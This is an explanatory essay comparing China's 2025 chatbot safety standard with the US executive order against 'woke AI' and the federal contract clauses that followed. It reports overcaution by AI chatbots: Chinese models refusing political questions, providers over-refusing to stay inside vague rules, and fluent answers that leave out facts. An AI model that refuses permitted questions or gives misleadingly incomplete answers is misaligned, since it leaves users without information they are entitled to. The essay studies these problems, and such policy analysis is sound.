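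The cap on wrongful refusals is the best idea in the standard, because it stops providers from passing by making their chatbots refuse everything. OpenAI's Model Spec has no such cap.

The pass marks are less demanding on any single subject than they look. If the question banks are the minimum size, a random draw would include about 25 questions on gender discrimination among the 1,000, and about 12 among the 300 that the chatbot should refuse. A chatbot could fail all of them and still pass both tests if it did well on the rest. A regulator that wanted to limit sexist output in particular would need a separate pass mark for it.

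Each provider also writes its own questions, so two chatbots that both score 95% may have taken tests of very different difficulty. Providers have an incentive to write easy questions, and requiring a minimum number of questions for each risk doesn't prevent this. Outside assessors or officials could catch it by using their own questions.

The 2025 standard is also slightly softer than its predecessor. The 90% mark for safe answers is still in the main text, but the two refusal thresholds have moved to an appendix "for reference", although a service that misses them is still non-compliant under that appendix. The standard's translators at Georgetown University, in a note to their English version, doubt how far China can enforce its stricter measures while AI companies compete so fiercely.

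Providers must also sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a term that covers everything in the first four groups of risks. They must monitor what users type as well. Under the 2024 document, providers were to take action, such as suspending the service, when a user entered forbidden content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets providers choose the number, but they must announce the rule to users.

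### What the rules do to refusals

Models from China refuse more questions about Chinese politics than other models do. DeepSeek's refusals in Dai and colleagues' monitoring are one example. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate.

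It is harder to say how much of this the 2023 measures and the later standards caused. China censored the internet long before it regulated chatbots, so much of what the censors removed is missing from the Chinese text available for training. Companies may also refuse more than the rules require because a wrong answer about the Communist Party could hurt them far more than an unhelpful one. Comparing a company's models from before and after a rule took effect would provide better evidence, though the company might have changed its training for other reasons.

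Counting refusals could also miss much of the effect. The bank of questions that a chatbot should answer covers China's political system and history, so a provider that blocked the whole subject would fail. The chatbot has to answer some of those questions without harming the national image, and the standard also asks providers to bring answers closer to "mainstream perception". The safest reply is therefore often one that sounds official. TC260's 2024 document went further and told providers to guide their models towards "positive" content.

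If a chatbot refuses to answer a student's question about the Cultural Revolution, the student knows that something is missing. A fluent answer that leaves out the killings is worse because the student may think it is complete. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI promised to tell users when local law made a model omit information. The Chinese standard requires providers to disclose the general limitations of their services, which is much less useful to someone reading a particular answer.

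### The US order on "woke AI"

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It sets two conditions for any large language model that a federal agency buys. Under the first, "truth-seeking", the model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into the model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

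Trump's stated reasons for the order include some real failures. One company's model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures, and another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of people of other races. The second complaint matches OpenAI's view that rules about race should protect everyone, including white people looking for a flat.

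The order's description of DEI is more contentious. It includes suppressing facts about race or sex, but also "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are subjects of academic research. If an official asked a model why speakers of African American English might do worse in automated job screening, Hofmann and colleagues' findings about dialect prejudice would be a truthful part of the answer, but a hostile reader could call them DEI. An order that demands neutrality is not itself neutral if it labels only one side's ideas as dogma. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* describes Trump's view as the inverse of President Biden's. Biden's own AI order had warned that careless use of AI could deepen discrimination.

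Trump's order binds only federal agencies. A company that never sells to the federal government can ignore it, and nobody can sue under it. The order states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. A vendor can also meet part of the neutrality condition by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. On that basis, xAI's July 2025 instruction to its chatbot to make "politically incorrect" claims might have been acceptable, because it was public.

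### How agencies put the order into contracts

The White House budget office issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It covers language models that executive agencies buy. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages compliance for them. Agencies do not have to apply it to models they get under free open-source licences. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

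The US order mostly requires paperwork. A vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, user guides and a way for users to report bad output. Mondaq's *In bid to ban woke AI, White House imposes transparency requirements* shows the difference between the order's name and its practical content. If an agency needs more assurance, it can ask which content the vendor's filters block and how the model did in tests for bias. One such test uses pairs of prompts, for example a request for a joke about a Democratic senator and the same request about a Republican, to check whether the model treats the parties differently by writing one joke and declining the other.

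The Department of Energy turned the principles into a contract clause in May 2026. Under its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The vendor must test for political and demographic bias and, at its own expense, fix any the government finds. If the vendor doesn't, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract.

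Under a literal reading of the clause, a model disfavours a viewpoint if it explains the case for a carbon tax but declines to make the case for white supremacy, because white supremacy is an ideology. No sensible official would enforce the clause that way, but its definition of neutrality does not rule out that reading.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, issued a contract clause around the end of September that mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. Vendors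 must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias or weakens the model's safeguards.

Companies had objected to the earlier draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes an industry coalition's complaint that contractors who only resell or host a model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". BSA, a software industry group, asked the government to use widely available tests instead of undisclosed ones. This was reasonable, because a vendor can hardly correct a bias it cannot measure.

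Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 reminded buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them template wording for contracts. An earlier Pentagon directive went further and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a critic who called that deadline "unrealistic for such a fundamentally difficult challenge".

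Grok has been the hardest test of the order. Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, was part of a coalition that told the budget office that buying or using Grok violated the order. Its examples included Grok's remarks about South Africa and the Holocaust. In March, Hickok wrote in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that the government was still expanding its use of Grok, including on a Pentagon platform with more than three million users. A White House official had told senators that the repercussions for selling an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok found that the administration had not yet imposed any.

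The version of Grok that the government buys may behave differently from the one on X, but outsiders cannot check, because vendors largely evaluate themselves and the public doesn't see the results. There is also a gap for existing contracts, which agencies need to change only where practicable or before extending them. xAI had signed one such contract in September 2025, an 18-month deal at 42 cents per agency.

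### The two standards compared

| | China's standard | US order and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of generative AI to the public | Federal agencies, and vendors through their contracts |
| What it covers | 31 risks, from subversion to discrimination | Truthfulness and ideological neutrality |
| How to tell | Numerical pass marks | No common score; each agency judges |
| Who tests | The provider or an outside assessor | Mainly the vendor, though agencies may run their own tests |
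| What happens after a failure | The provider must explain or correct it, and may have trouble registering | Correction, then possible loss of payment or of the contract |

The two standards would give different results for the paragraph about Black people's intelligence that Meta's leaked rules allowed. China's test would count it as a failure because it discriminates by ethnicity. The US order could allow it as an ideological judgment that the user requested, although a model that presented it as established fact would have trouble meeting the order's truth-seeking condition. The order contains no general rule against demeaning content, insults or pornography, so it is a poor substitute for a content standard, even for a government office that needs a polite assistant.

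### The case for public standards

The best argument for letting governments set limits is that somebody will set them anyway. The public had no say in Meta's rules on chatbots flirting with children. A legislature can hold hearings, and voters can remove its members if they dislike the result.

This argument supports democratic procedure more than government as such, and neither standard fully followed such a procedure. Chinese voters cannot remove the officials who decide what harms the national image. Trump was elected, but he issued his order without a vote in Congress. The GSA clause comes closer, because the agency took two rounds of public comment and removed wording that commenters had criticised. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the change with "hallelujah" and called the old requirement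 unworkable.

A common standard should also make chatbots easier to compare and spare companies from guessing what each customer or regulator wants. Neither government has managed this well. Chinese providers write their own test questions, and a vendor that sells the same model to the Energy Department and through the GSA faces two definitions of good behaviour. A shared bank of test questions, with some kept secret so that companies could not train for them, would improve consistency more than another statement of principles.

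Governments have their clearest advantage in enforcement. OpenAI can change its Model Spec whenever it likes, and users who object can only complain or leave. A regulator can refuse to register a chatbot, and an agency can withhold payment. But these powers matter only if officials are willing to use them against a company they favour, and Hickok's account of Grok gives reason to doubt that they are.

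### The case against them

A state that can make chatbots refuse to tell racist jokes can use the same methods to block criticism of itself. China's standard already does this, as providers use the same question banks and pass marks for discrimination and subversion. Turkey's order against Grok's insults to President Erdoğan shows that the danger exists outside China too. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably prevent Congress from applying a list like China's to private chatbots, but governments have more freedom to choose which chatbots they buy.

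Defenders of public standards can reply that every law on speech carries this risk, and that many democracies punish incitement to hatred without banning criticism of ministers. That reply works for narrow rules backed by independent courts, but not for a rule whose central term means whatever an official decides.

Both standards contain vague terms. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will that she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared it could become code for refusing to work with a company because officials had decided that some content was ideological. China's standard sets an exact refusal rate of 95%, but people still have to decide which questions a chatbot should refuse and which it should answer, and a question about Taiwan's independence could go in either group.

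Vague rules also encourage caution, because a provider that doesn't know where the limit is can protect itself by staying well inside it. The user then sees only a bland answer. China's cap on wrongful refusals helps in part, but it applies only to the questions a provider has chosen for its question bank.

A standard can also affect people it does not formally cover, because a company may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the US government. Trump evidently hoped for this. On the day he signed the order, he encouraged "all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The pressure to change the model for everyone should be weaker where a system prompt is enough to change its behaviour, because a vendor can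 write one prompt for the government and another for everyone else.

China's rules can have wider effects because some of them apply to training data. If a provider filters out material before training, a system prompt cannot put it back. When a company such as DeepSeek publishes its model's weights, someone in Brazil who runs the model on their own computer may encounter gaps or refusals that result from Chinese law. Further training can remove some of these, but most users will never try it.

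Under the US guidance, an agency seeking fuller information from a vendor can request details of any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's regulations. This covers European rules against illegal hate speech as well as Chinese rules against subversion, so a vendor may have to explain filters it tightened to comply with European law.
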